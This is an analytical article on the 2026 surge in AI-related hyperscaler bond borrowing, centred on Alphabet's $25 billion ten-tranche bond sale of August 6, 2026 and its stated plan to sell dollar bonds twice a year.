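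The bond found buyers at that price. In early trading its spread narrowed to about 260 basis points, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). It had been sold at a yield about 40 basis points above that of a similar bond for a Meta site in Louisiana, so it was probably a little too cheap. Lenders were still funding AI projects, but they wanted much higher yields.

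### How far orders fell

Investors placed nearly $5 of orders for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds on sale in February, but less than $2 in July. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published these figures on July 15 in *Cover Ratios for Hyperscaler Bonds Declining* (2026), using Bloomberg data. Reuters and Fortune then repeated the drop, which was the month's most widely repeated statistic.

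The drop was real, but the figures probably exaggerate it. February's figure of nearly five is close to the ratio that Alphabet's peak order book would give. July's big hyperscaler sale, as of the 15th, was Amazon's, and its ratio fell below two only after the banks tightened the spread. If Apollo's chart compares a peak order book with a final one, part of the drop comes from the change of measure.

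The table uses the highest reported orders for each sale.

| Date in 2026 | Borrower | Amount sold | Highest reported orders | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Alphabet | $20 billion | over $100 billion | over 5 |
| March | Amazon | $37 billion | about $120 billion | 3.2 to 3.4 |
| April 30 | Meta | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |
| June 23 | SpaceX | $25 billion | nearly $90 billion | 3.6 |
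| July 7 | Amazon | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 |
| July 27 | BlackRock vehicle for Meta | $12.55 billion | $20 billion | 1.6 |

Measured this way, orders per dollar halved between Alphabet's February sale and Amazon's July sale. The average for all investment-grade dollar sales in 2026 was about four, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*, so hyperscalers had gone from above average to well below it. Ma adds that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point from February to July. Investors were still willing to buy company bonds, but they had become choosier about those from hyperscalers.

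A higher ratio of orders to the amount on sale also does not guarantee that the price will do better afterward. SpaceX's sale drew $3.60 of orders for each dollar on sale and the price then fell sharply, while the El Paso bond drew $1.60 and rose.

### Why a safe company pays more when it borrows a lot

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle issued about $194 billion of bonds between January 1 and July 7, 2026, 79% more than in all of 2025, according to Murugaboopathy. Amazon issued $92 billion of that. The count excludes Microsoft, usually listed among the five hyperscalers, as well as SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, which each sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Bloomberg's wider count of global AI-linked debt reached about $335 billion by July 7.

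The hyperscalers issued just $17 billion of debt in 2024, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* In May, Quartz (2026) cited a Bank of America forecast that the five companies would borrow about $140 billion a year over the next three years, but four of them had together borrowed more than that by early July. Goldman Sachs expected borrowing of $400 billion in 2027, while J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected $220 billion to $300 billion.

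Selling a new bond can lower the price of a company's old ones. Suppose a company has a 30-year bond that pays 5.5% and trades at its face value of $1,000. If it sells a new 30-year bond at 5.7%, the old bond's price falls to about $972. The company is as safe as it was the day before, but its existing lenders have lost 2.8%. If they expect it to borrow again in six months, they will ask for a higher yield now to make up for the next loss. A higher spending forecast can therefore push spreads up before the company sells any new bonds.

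In July, Amazon's new bond sale added about 20 basis points to the spread on a 30-year bond the company had issued earlier in the year, the fund manager Sage Advisory told Reuters. By July 28, 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 had higher yields than on the day of their sale, with a median rise of about 22 basis points. That rise is in yields, not spreads, so it includes any rise in Treasury yields and can't be attributed to the hyperscalers alone.

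Funds' limits on lending to any one borrower make matters worse. A fund that limits its holdings in the whole technology sector can also be unable to buy Alphabet's bonds because it has bought too many of Amazon's. Sage Advisory estimated that the hyperscalers' dollar debt had more than doubled since September 2025, to over $360 billion, and few investors are likely to have raised their limits that fast.

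But bond indexes, which many funds use as a benchmark, can lead funds to buy more of a heavy borrower's bonds. Indexes usually weight each company by its outstanding debt, so a company that borrows more becomes a larger part of the index. If the hyperscalers' share of an index rises from 5% to 10%, a $10 billion fund that copies the index has to raise its holdings of their bonds from $500 million to $1 billion, regardless of price, by selling other companies' bonds. But if one company reaches 2.5% of the index and a fund's limit for any one company is 2%, the fund can't hold as much of that company's debt as the index does. J.P. Morgan Asset Management thinks hyperscalers could make up nearly 10% of the US investment-grade market by 2030.

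A few companies can then move the whole index. The bond manager PIMCO compared the US investment-grade index with a version that leaves out the five hyperscalers and found that a gap between the two had opened in 2026, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. PIMCO points out that a recovery in hyperscaler bonds would also improve the index.

Funds may be more exposed to AI than the indexes show. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says that a growing share of data center debt is in private placements and other bonds that the main corporate indexes leave out. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international body owned by central banks, has also pointed out that much of the borrowing is done by separate companies that rely on long leases, according to Capacity. The BIS is concerned about disclosure, but a fund that can't see where the debt is will also struggle to tell how much it has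 lent indirectly to the same few companies.

Bond sales on this scale are not necessarily dangerous. The six largest US banks together issue about $157 billion of bonds a year, and investors have long been used to buying them. But hyperscalers' bond sales have grown to that size very quickly, and most of their bonds add to their debt instead of replacing old bonds.

### Supply or credit risk?

In July JPMorgan's strategists blamed the wider spreads on supply, not fear of default. They described the widening as an attempt to price in "an accelerating pace of issuance." JPMorgan had just helped manage Amazon's sale, so it had a reason to be reassuring.

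PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared bonds that Amazon and Alphabet had sold in euros with the companies' dollar bonds of equal sensitivity to interest rates. By August 4 the euro bonds had done better. A default would hurt both groups of lenders, so fear of default should have widened both spreads. PIMCO concluded that investors were tired of the dollar bonds. The comparison is imperfect because different investors buy in the two markets and European ones may have been slower to worry, but the companies' finances alone don't easily explain the gap.

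The stock market gives some support to the same view. Alphabet's results set off a wider fall in technology shares on July 23, and Meta's shares fell after its own results on July 29. Bonds reacted much less. *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026), by the index provider MSCI, describes default risk as extremely remote at most of these companies, except Oracle, whose spreads were already higher. But MSCI also found that since July 21 the spreads of every company it counts as a hyperscaler, except Apple, had tended to widen when that company's shares fell, a pattern that is normal for weak borrowers but unusual for very strong ones. This finding was based on little more than a week of trading, and it may only show that the same worries about AI were affecting both markets.

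J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that spreads have closely followed the companies' free cash flow. That fits either explanation, because a company with less free cash flow is a slightly weaker borrower and also has to sell more bonds. The two causes were hard to separate for Alphabet in July, when it reported a cash shortfall and announced more spending on the same day.

The extra cost to the companies has been small so far. The median spread on new hyperscaler bonds maturing in more than 20 years rose from 108.5 basis points in 2025 to 118 in 2026, and spreads on shorter bonds also rose by about 10 basis points. On $25 billion of bonds, an extra 10 basis points costs $25 million a year, which is how much operating income Alphabet earned every 80 minutes in the second quarter.

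Heavy borrowing can also raise Treasury yields, the other part of the interest rate a company pays. Bank of America thought Amazon's sale had helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points in a day. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the effect should be strongest when investors treat AI bonds as a close substitute for Treasuries. As hyperscalers' spreads move closer to those of ordinary companies, their bonds become a poorer substitute.

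### Insurance against default

An investor with too many AI bonds can buy a credit default swap instead of selling them. The swap is a contract that works like insurance against a company's default. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and buys a swap at 80 basis points. The fund pays the seller $80,000 a year. If the company defaults and its bonds turn out to be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund $6 million, which covers the loss. If the company doesn't default, the fund loses only its premiums.

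Swaps can help a company borrow. A fund that has insured part of its holdings may be willing to keep them, or even buy more. A bank that has lent heavily to data centers can buy protection on a hyperscaler instead of calling in its loans.

But the price of the insurance also affects the price of the bonds. If an investor can earn 80 basis points by selling a swap on a company whose bonds pay a spread of 60, they have little reason to buy the bonds until the spread rises or the swap gets cheaper. A rush to buy protection can therefore make borrowing more expensive for the company, even if most of the buyers only want to limit their risk. Speculators who own none of the bonds can also buy swaps, and they profit if the premium rises.

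Swaps on SpaceX began to trade actively in the same week as its bonds. By July 29 swap premiums on AI companies had started to rise, according to Apollo's *The Market Is Asking Questions* (2026), which lists doubts about whether the companies' spending would pay off fast enough and how they were financing it. Premiums also rise when more investors want to insure against default by the same few companies, so they aren't a direct measure of the chance of default.

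### The first days of August

The market improved at the start of August, helped by a rise in Treasury prices, Bloomberg reported in Advisor Perspectives. Sage Advisory had seen the same pattern after earlier large sales, when spreads widened, settled and then recovered a little. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, said investors had reacted well to corporate bonds for a few days, especially those of technology companies, but that another large sale would "still test the depth of that."

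## The $25 billion sale of August 6, 2026

Alphabet returned to the dollar bond market on Thursday, August 6, fifteen days after raising its spending forecast. Treasury prices had risen for three days, and investors had begun to buy technology bonds again after the July sell-off. Waiting until Friday would have been risky because the government was due to publish the July jobs report at 8:30 that morning, and the report often moves yields sharply.

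### From price talk to settlement

Like February's sale, this one began with a preliminary SEC filing that left the amounts and interest rates open. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo led it. Four of them had also led the February sale, and Citigroup and Morgan Stanley replaced Deutsche Bank and RBC.

Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a running list of new corporate bonds, showed initial price talk of about 60 basis points over Treasuries for the two-year notes, 70 for the three-year notes and 155 for the 40-year notes. Alphabet hadn't settled the size, but a source told Reuters that it was looking for $20 billion to $25 billion, according to Channel Insider.

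Orders had reached about $115 billion by 1:48 p.m., according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (*Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求*, 2026). The banks then tightened the spread. The final spread on the 40-year notes was 130 basis points, 25 less than the opening offer, according to a 4:54 p.m. news flash from Sina Finance (*谷歌母公司Alphabet发行250亿美元投资级债券，共十种*, 2026). The banks had cut February's 40-year spread by the same amount, from about 120 to 95.

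Alphabet raised $25 billion, the top of its range. In February it had raised $5 billion more than investors expected. During the August sale, the banks told investors that the company planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year.

Buyers were due to pay on Monday, August 10, the second business day after the sale, so some lists of new bonds use that date.

### Ten bonds

Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Alphabet, gives the same amounts and coupons for the ten tranches as *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering* by Davis Polk, which represented the banks. The repayment months and the starting rates on the floating-rate notes come from The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026).

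| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest in a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | $750 million | floating, 4.078% at first | $31 million |
| August 2028 | $1.25 billion | 4.500% | $56 million |
| August 2029 | $500 million | floating, 4.238% at first | $21 million |
| August 2029 | $2 billion | 4.625% | $93 million |
| August 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% | $171 million |
| August 2033 | $2.5 billion | 5.200% | $130 million |
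| August 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.450% | $245 million |
| February 2046 | $3 billion | 6.250% | $188 million |
| February 2056 | $4.5 billion | 6.375% | $287 million |
| August 2066 | $2.5 billion | 6.500% | $163 million |

The DESK gives a total of $24.15 billion, but the amounts in its own article add up to $25 billion. It also describes the 4.5% notes due in 2028 as floating-rate. Both look like mistakes.

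The fixed-rate notes, $23.75 billion in all, cost Alphabet about $1.33 billion a year in interest, an average of 5.6%. The floating-rate notes add about $52 million a year at their starting rates. If Alphabet repays no notes early, it will pay about $23 billion in interest, nearly as much as it borrowed. The three longest notes account for about 80% of that interest but only 40% of the amount borrowed.

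February's sale had seven parts, the shortest due in three years. The August sale added two-year notes and floating-rate notes, which together raised $2.5 billion, half of the $5 billion increase in size from February. These notes gave Alphabet more to offer short-term bond funds and company treasurers, who rarely want 30-year bonds. Alphabet also doubled the 20-year part, from $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

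The coupon on the floating-rate notes follows SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing overnight against Treasuries. The two-year floating-rate notes started with a coupon 0.42 percentage points below that of the fixed-rate notes due at the same time, but the gap would narrow if the Federal Reserve raised rates. Traders expected increases of about 0.33 points by the end of the year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Ignoring AI CapEx Concerns! Alphabet Plans $25 Billion Bond Issuance* (2026). If those increases came as expected and then stopped, the floating-rate notes would still be slightly cheaper for Alphabet. If SOFR rose by a full point, all of the new floating-rate notes together would cost Alphabet an extra $12.5 million a year, less than 1% of the interest on the whole sale.

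### What the money is for

According to Cleary Gottlieb's notice, Alphabet will use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt." This wording commits the company to almost nothing, though Alphabet has been more specific at other times. It set aside part of its 2020 bonds for environmental and social projects, and two months before the August sale it told buyers of its new shares that their money might go toward AI infrastructure.

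Alphabet may have used some of the August money to repay its $2 billion note from 2016, which fell due on August 15, five days after the sale settled. That note cost $40 million a year in interest, compared with $109 million a year for the same amount borrowed through the new ten-year notes.

The other $23 billion has no such obvious use. But Alphabet's capital expenditure was likely to exceed its operating cash by $30 billion to $40 billion in the second half of 2026. Without that building program, a company as profitable as Alphabet would not have needed to borrow $25 billion in August. In this sense the bonds pay for AI, and headlines saying so are fair, although some of the servers also run Search and YouTube.

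But Alphabet could have built the same data centers without these bonds. It had added about $35 billion to its cash and securities in the first half of the year, enough to cover most or all of the likely gap. Selling bonds let it keep that money for acquisitions, a bad year, or 2027, when it expected to increase spending significantly again. The bonds therefore support Alphabet's cash reserve at least as directly as they support any data center.

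The distinction makes little practical difference to the lenders, because Alphabet will pay them from the income of the whole company, most of which still comes from advertising.

### How much of the concession was left

The spreads first offered were up to 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing bonds, according to the Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives, which called this more generous than usual for a highly rated company. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said in the same report that such deals "need higher concessions due to investor appetite softening."

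The Next Web conflates the concession with the spread over Treasuries. No report gives the concession at the final price, but the opening terms set a limit on it.

The 40-year notes opened at 155 basis points and finished at 130. If their opening concession was 40, Alphabet's comparable old bonds were trading at about 115, which would leave a final concession of 15. A smaller opening concession would have left less, so the final concession was at most 15 basis points, measured against that morning's prices.

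The banks seem to have cut the spread on the shorter notes by more. The three-year notes opened at about 70 basis points over Treasuries. They carry a coupon of 4.625%, and three-year Treasuries yielded 4.30% that afternoon. Companies normally set the coupon at or just below the yield, so the final spread was probably about 34 basis points, a cut of about 36. Even if the notes had opened with the full 40 basis points of concession, only about 4 would have been left.

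A reasonable guess for the concession on the whole sale is 5 to 15 basis points, or $12.5 million to $37.5 million a year on $25 billion. That would be fairly small. Alphabet paid a concession of 8.8 basis points on its euro bonds in May, and Bank of America estimated that Amazon paid 18 to 21 on the longest bonds it sold in July.

Alphabet sold its 40-year bonds at 130 basis points over Treasuries, a wider spread than the roughly 125 Amazon had paid on bonds of the same maturity on July 7. The concession was small because Alphabet's existing bonds had already lost value before the sale. At the end of June, the long-dated bonds it had sold in February still traded at narrower spreads than when they were issued, which for the 40-year notes means less than 95 basis points. By the morning of August 6, similar bonds were at 115 or more.

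If rumors of the sale had widened the spreads on Alphabet's old bonds by 5 basis points, the measured concession would be 5 basis points too small. The true cost of selling $25 billion of new bonds is therefore probably somewhat higher than the concession.

### Why the bonds cost more than in February

The February notes had an average coupon of 4.8%, based on the amounts in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). August's fixed-rate notes averaged 5.6%. Hardly any of the difference comes from the mix of maturities. If Alphabet had sold February's mix at August's coupons, the average would have been 5.56%, and annual interest on the same $20 billion would have been $151 million higher.

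Both the Treasury yield and the spread had risen since February. February's 40-year notes yielded 5.794%, a spread of 0.95 percentage points over the 4.844% yield on 30-year Treasuries, the usual benchmark for bonds this long. 30-year Treasuries yielded 5.21% on the afternoon of August 6, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026). Adding the final spread of 1.3 points gives a yield of about 6.51% for the new 40-year notes, which is consistent with their 6.5% coupon.

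The yield on Alphabet's 40-year debt rose by about 0.72 percentage points in six months. Higher Treasury yields account for 0.37 points of the rise and a wider spread for 0.35. The estimate could be off by a few hundredths of a point, because the Treasury yield at pricing may have differed slightly from the one in Briefing.com's update.

The split was very different for the shorter notes. The next table compares the spreads at Alphabet's last three dollar sales, in basis points. The November and February spreads come from MNI. The August spreads, except the 40-year figure, are estimated by comparing each coupon with that afternoon's Treasury yield, and could be off by 2 or 3 basis points.

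| Length | November 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in coupon since February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 27 | about 34 | 93 |
| 5 years | 40 | 43 | about 50 | 78 |
| 10 years | 62 | 63 | about 80 | 65 |
| 30 years | 82 | 83 | about 118 | 73 |
| 40 years | none sold | 95 | 130 | 75 |

The spreads barely moved from November to February, although Alphabet had nearly doubled its spending in between. In Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026), John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook said the company had paid "very, very skinny spreads" in the February sale. By August, the spreads on the three-year and five-year notes had still grown by only about 7 basis points, and Treasury yields explain more than nine-tenths of the increase in the cost of those notes. The spread explains about half of the increase on the 30-year and 40-year notes.

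The August sale included $22.5 billion of fixed-rate notes that had a counterpart in February. Alphabet pays about $169 million a year more in interest on them than it would have at February's coupons. Higher Treasury yields account for roughly $120 million of the difference, so most of the extra cost did not reflect investors' view of Alphabet. Wider spreads account for the other $50 million or so, an estimate that uses interpolated spreads for the 7-year and 20-year notes.

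On August 13 the US government sold $25 billion of 30-year bonds at a yield of 5.216%, its highest since 2001. *Costliest U.S. bond sale since 2001 is investor warning to Bessent* (Ritchie, 2026) attributes the high yield to investors' demand for more compensation to finance a growing deficit. The high yield raised the cost of 30-year dollar borrowing that week for every company, however safe.

Alphabet's sale may have slightly raised the Treasury yields used to price its own bonds. Wallstreetcn reported that yields rose by 3 to 4 basis points across maturities on news of the sale. This is plausible, because investors sell Treasuries to make room for a large corporate bond, and banks and borrowers sell them to hedge against a rise in yields before the price is set. But Briefing.com lists several other reasons for the fall in Treasury prices that day, including higher oil prices and a report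 that the Federal Reserve's chairman was open to raising rates. The 30-year yield rose by only 4 basis points that day, so Alphabet's share was probably smaller. Even the full 4 basis points would have cost the company less than $10 million a year.

Spreads widened much more on the long bonds than on the short ones, and fear of further borrowing could explain why. If heavy borrowing pushed Alphabet's spreads up by another 20 basis points, a three-year note would lose about 0.6% of its price and a 40-year note about 2.8%. Investors who fear more supply will therefore demand much more extra yield on the long notes. Investors who doubt that Alphabet will still be dominant in the 2050s will do the same, so the pattern doesn't settle whether supply or credit risk was to blame. It is evidence against any fear that Alphabet might struggle to pay in the next few years, since that would have shown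 up in the short notes' spreads.

Buyers had a recent example of the risk in February's 40-year notes, which cost about $993 for each $1,000 of face value. At the yields of August 6, they were worth between $893 and $912, a drop of 8% to 10% in six months. They had paid about 3% in interest over that time. A fund that reports the value of its holdings every day had to show the loss, even if it planned to keep the notes.

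### How strong was the demand?

Only Oracle and Amazon had drawn larger order books in 2026, according to The Next Web. Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers, also sold $25 billion of bonds, a week before Alphabet's February sale. Its orders must therefore have exceeded $4.60 for each dollar of bonds sold. All order figures in the table are peak orders.

| Date | Borrower | Amount sold | Peak orders | Orders per dollar |
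|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | about $90 billion | 5.1 |
| Early February 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion | over $115 billion | over 4.6 |
| February 9, 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | over $100 billion | over 5 |
| March 2026 | Amazon | $37 billion | about $120 billion | 3.2 |
| July 7, 2026 | Amazon | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 |
| August 6, 2026 | Alphabet | $25 billion | about $115 billion | 4.6 |

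Alphabet's total orders grew with each of its sales, but the sales grew faster, so the ratio of orders to bonds sold fell from 5.1 to 4.6. Amazon's March order book was among the year's largest mainly because Amazon was borrowing so much. Alphabet's August ratio was a little above the 2026 average of about four for investment-grade dollar bonds, and nearly double Amazon's ratio a month earlier.

No report gives the size of the order book after the banks tightened the spread, but two estimates suggest that orders still comfortably covered the sale. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao found that orders fell by an average of 0.8% for each basis point cut from the spread. At that rate, a cut of 25 basis points would have left about $92 billion of orders, or 3.7 times the amount on sale. If Alphabet instead lost a third of its orders, as Amazon did in July, about $76 billion was left, or three times the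 amount on sale.

These figures suggest that demand was strong. Alphabet raised the most it had asked for, and its banks tightened the spread by 25 basis points from the opening offer. Trzcinka had said the sale would test whether the banks could do this without offering investors better terms in return. The week before, the banks selling the El Paso bond for Meta's data center had failed to tighten the spread.

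But the banks opened with a generous spread, 35 basis points wider than in February. They then tightened it by as much as they had in February, so the final spread was also 35 basis points wider. Orders per dollar of bonds sold were only slightly lower than in February. This is what one would expect if investors had become less keen and the banks had offered a higher spread until demand recovered. Investors placed the $115 billion of orders at an opening spread of 155 basis points, so we can infer very little from that total about how many would have lent at February's final spread of 95.

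Probably very few buyers would have accepted a spread of 95. On the morning of the sale, a fund could buy Alphabet's older long-dated bonds at a spread of about 115 or more, so it had no reason to take less on a new one. Extrapolating from the Hotchkiss figures would suggest that about $60 billion of orders could have survived a cut from 155 to 95. But those figures come from much smaller cuts, and they don't apply here because a sensible buyer drops out altogether once the new bond pays less than the old ones.

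Alphabet did have to pay investors more, at least on the long bonds. The Next Web's statement that it "had to pay up" is therefore more accurate than saying demand was simply strong, but it attributes too much of the increase to the sale itself. Of the 35 extra basis points on the 40-year notes, no more than 15 were a concession to that day's buyers. The other 20 or more were already reflected in the price of Alphabet's existing bonds before the banks took their first order. Some of that earlier widening probably came from investors preparing for a sale like this one, so the sale may have started raising Alphabet's borrowing costs in July.

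## The plan to sell dollar bonds twice a year

While taking orders on August 6, Alphabet's banks told investors that the company planned to borrow in the US bond market twice a year. Investors had good reason to care when the next sale would come, because Amazon had returned to that market without warning a month earlier and Alphabet's older bonds had lost value since then.

### What the banks told investors

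Everything public about the plan seems to come from one Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the sale. Other outlets repeated it with small differences. Outlook Business (2026) writes that Alphabet informed investors through the banks managing the sale, while Channel Insider says it told bond dealers, who are usually the same banks. *Alphabet seeks up to US25 billion from its latest bond sale* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, says Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's details of the offering.

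As of early December 2026, Alphabet doesn't appear to have repeated the plan in a filing, on an earnings call or at a conference. In the presentation for its June share sale, Alphabet (2026) said it would fund its investments "in a balanced way" from operating cash, debt and equity, but gave no dates. In October, Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, promised more detail on 2027 spending, though not on borrowing, with the next quarterly results.

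It isn't clear whether two sales a year is a maximum. Yicai says Alphabet probably wanted to calm fears that technology companies would sell too many bonds, which makes sense only if investors had expected more than two sales a year. The Next Web instead calls the plan a "twice-a-year habit", a sign that Alphabet will keep borrowing. Whether the plan is good news for lenders depends on how many sales they had expected, and few can have hoped for none after July's spending forecast.

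Alphabet was already selling dollar bonds twice a year. It raised $22.5 billion from sales in the spring and November of 2025, then $45 billion in 2026, with $20 billion in February and $25 billion in August. Its dollar borrowing doubled while the number of sales stayed the same, so a twice-a-year schedule doesn't by itself limit how much the company borrows.

Alphabet has no obligation to keep to the plan. Its bond contracts don't limit further borrowing, and an investor who bought bonds in August could not have demanded repayment if the company had sold more in October. The only penalty would be a higher spread at later sales. If breaking the plan added 10 basis points to the next $45 billion of bonds, it would cost Alphabet $45 million a year. That is a reason not to break the plan for convenience, but it would hardly stop a company of this size from borrowing for a large acquisition.

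### What a timetable is worth

Suppose a fund is considering buying Alphabet's 40-year notes and selling them in three months. It believes another Alphabet bond sale would widen the spread by 10 basis points, which would cut the price of the notes by about 1.4%. If it sees an even chance of a bond sale in those three months, its expected loss is 0.7%, so it will pay 0.7% less for the notes. That raises the yield by about 5 basis points.

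Now the banks say that the next sale is probably six months away, so the fund lowers its estimate of the chance to one in ten and asks for only 1 extra basis point. If every buyer reasoned this way, Alphabet would save 4 basis points, or $10 million a year on $25 billion of bonds.

A pension fund that plans to keep the notes for decades gains less from knowing the date of the next sale, because the sale will happen either way. If investors roughly know how much Alphabet will borrow in a year, the price of its bonds should already reflect most of that amount, however many sales it takes. The timetable mainly helps long-term holders prepare. An insurer close to its limit on technology bonds can let some mature or set aside new premiums, instead of having to make room for the new notes in a single morning.

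Not knowing the amount is a bigger problem for long-term lenders. *Leverage Dynamics without Commitment* (2021), by the economists Peter DeMarzo and Zhiguo He, models a company that can issue debt whenever it likes and can't commit to stop. In the model, lenders expect the later borrowing and charge higher spreads in advance, which cancels out the entire tax advantage of new debt. A promise about frequency alone wouldn't change that result, because the company could make each sale larger.

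Selling bonds only twice a year also has a cost, because Alphabet has to borrow well before it needs the money. Suppose it raises $45 billion a year, spends it evenly, pays 5.6% on the bonds and earns 4% on the unspent money. With two sales a year, it holds an average of $11.25 billion in unspent money. With six smaller sales, it would hold $3.75 billion. Holding the extra $7.5 billion costs about $120 million over the year. If selling less often lowers the interest rate by 5 basis points, Alphabet saves $22.5 million a year on those bonds and recovers the $120 million in a little over five years. Many of its bonds run much longer than that, so the plan could still be worthwhile, but the gain is small on these assumptions.

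### The Treasury's calendar

The US Treasury is the standard example of a borrower that chose to be predictable. In the early 1970s it still chose the maturity of its new notes and bonds one sale at a time. *The Emergence of "Regular and Predictable" as a Treasury Debt Management Strategy* (2007), by Kenneth Garbade of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the deficit grew unusually fast in 1975 and the Treasury financed it with a flurry of irregular sales, some of which surprised investors and disrupted the market. Officials then moved toward a regular schedule, and by 1982 they had stopped ad hoc sales of notes and bonds.

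The hyperscalers were in a fairly similar position in 2026, since they too had suddenly begun to borrow much more, at times investors couldn't foresee. But it is hard to say how much the Treasury's policy saves. Yields around 1980 moved mainly with inflation and the Federal Reserve's response to it, so comparing borrowing costs before and after the change gives very weak evidence of the savings.

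Selling bonds has a cost even when the date is well known. Dong Lou, Hongjun Yan and Jinfan Zhang found in *Anticipated and Repeated Shocks in Liquid Markets* (2013) that Treasury prices fall in the few days before an auction and recover soon afterward, even though the Treasury has already announced the date and amount. They link this to dealers' limited capacity to take on risk and to investors who are slow to move their money. They estimate the cost at 9 to 18 basis points of the amount sold, as a one-time loss in price rather than a yearly yield. On a $25 billion sale, that would be $22.5 million to $45 million. The study doesn't show that surprise auctions would be cheaper, and they could easily be worse.

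Alphabet's bonds are harder to trade than Treasuries, so the same effect could be larger. If everyone expects a sale in February, dealers may sell Alphabet's older bonds in January to make room for the new ones, raising the spread before the banks take any orders.

Alphabet has also given only the number of sales it plans, whereas the Treasury publishes the sizes of its coming note and bond auctions every three months. The Treasury has to borrow at whatever yield the market sets, but Alphabet can wait for a good moment, use its savings or sell shares. Lenders may therefore suspect that Alphabet borrows when it knows something they don't. A fixed date would ease that suspicion, but "twice a year" still leaves the company months to choose from. In practice the choice is narrower, because Alphabet's last four dollar sales all came within about two weeks of its quarterly results, when investors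 had fresh figures.

The Treasury is also the only seller of Treasuries, while Alphabet can't control when Amazon, Meta or Oracle sell bonds. Their bonds count toward the same limit at funds that cap their technology holdings. If Amazon sells $30 billion of bonds in the last week of January, it may use up the room that funds had kept for Alphabet in February. If only Alphabet follows a timetable, it could even help its rivals, since they would know when to sell first.

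### What the plan leaves open

Bonds in other currencies don't seem to count toward the two sales. Alphabet issued $35.8 billion of them in the first nine months of 2026, alongside $45 billion of dollar notes, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). About 44% of its new bonds were therefore outside the plan. The $35.8 billion includes the Australian dollar bonds described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), which Alphabet sold three weeks after the August dollar sale.

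The plan addresses dollar bondholders' worry that Alphabet will sell too many dollar bonds, but does almost nothing about the worry that it will borrow too much. Bonds in other currencies put less pressure on the dollar market because many of their buyers are different. But Alphabet's notes in all currencies rank equally, according to Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), so in a default a billion dollars of euro debt would dilute a dollar bondholder's claim as much as a billion of dollar debt.

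Alphabet can also sell shares at any time, and bondholders have little reason to object. It raised $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

Alphabet could borrow between bond sales by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell mainly to money market funds and repay within about nine months. If it needed $10 billion in May, it could sell commercial paper and repay it from an August bond sale. It would still sell bonds only twice a year, but part of the August proceeds would go to repaying money it had already spent. Alphabet can also borrow from banks. On June 30 it had $11.7 billion of credit facilities and had used $1.3 billion of them.

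Leases are a larger gap in the plan. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data center and rents it to Alphabet, much as Meta rents its El Paso site. Alphabet sells no bonds, but investors still have to buy $10 billion of debt that depends on Alphabet's rent payments.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on September 30 Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started. It had also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, up from $7.6 billion of guarantees three months earlier. Alphabet will pay on these only if the other companies fail to, so they aren't equivalent to $98.5 billion of borrowing. But they let developers borrow partly on the strength of Alphabet's credit, and the funds that buy Alphabet's bonds may also end up holding some of that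 debt.

### How much of the gap two sales would fill

The two dollar bond sales in 2026 raised $45 billion, which comes close to covering the gap between what Alphabet's operations bring in and what it spends on capital expenditure and dividends. Operations brought in $127.1 billion in the first nine months, or about $42 billion a quarter. If the fourth quarter is similar, the year's total will be about $170 billion, against planned capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion. Dividends of about $11 billion bring the gap to between $37 billion and $47 billion. Alphabet also spent money on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, which helps explain why it raised so much from foreign bonds and new shares as well.

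Alphabet hasn't given a figure for capital expenditure in 2027, but it expects another increase. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of the 2026 budget is for servers. If operating cash flow grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would reach about $190 billion, leaving about $178 billion after $12 billion in dividends. The table shows how much of the gap between that amount and capital expenditure two bond sales would cover if they raised a total of $40 billion or $50 billion.

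| Capital expenditure in 2027 | Gap after dividends | Covered by $40 billion | Covered by $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225 billion | $47 billion | 85% | all of it |
| $250 billion | $72 billion | 56% | 69% |
| $300 billion | $122 billion | 33% | 41% |

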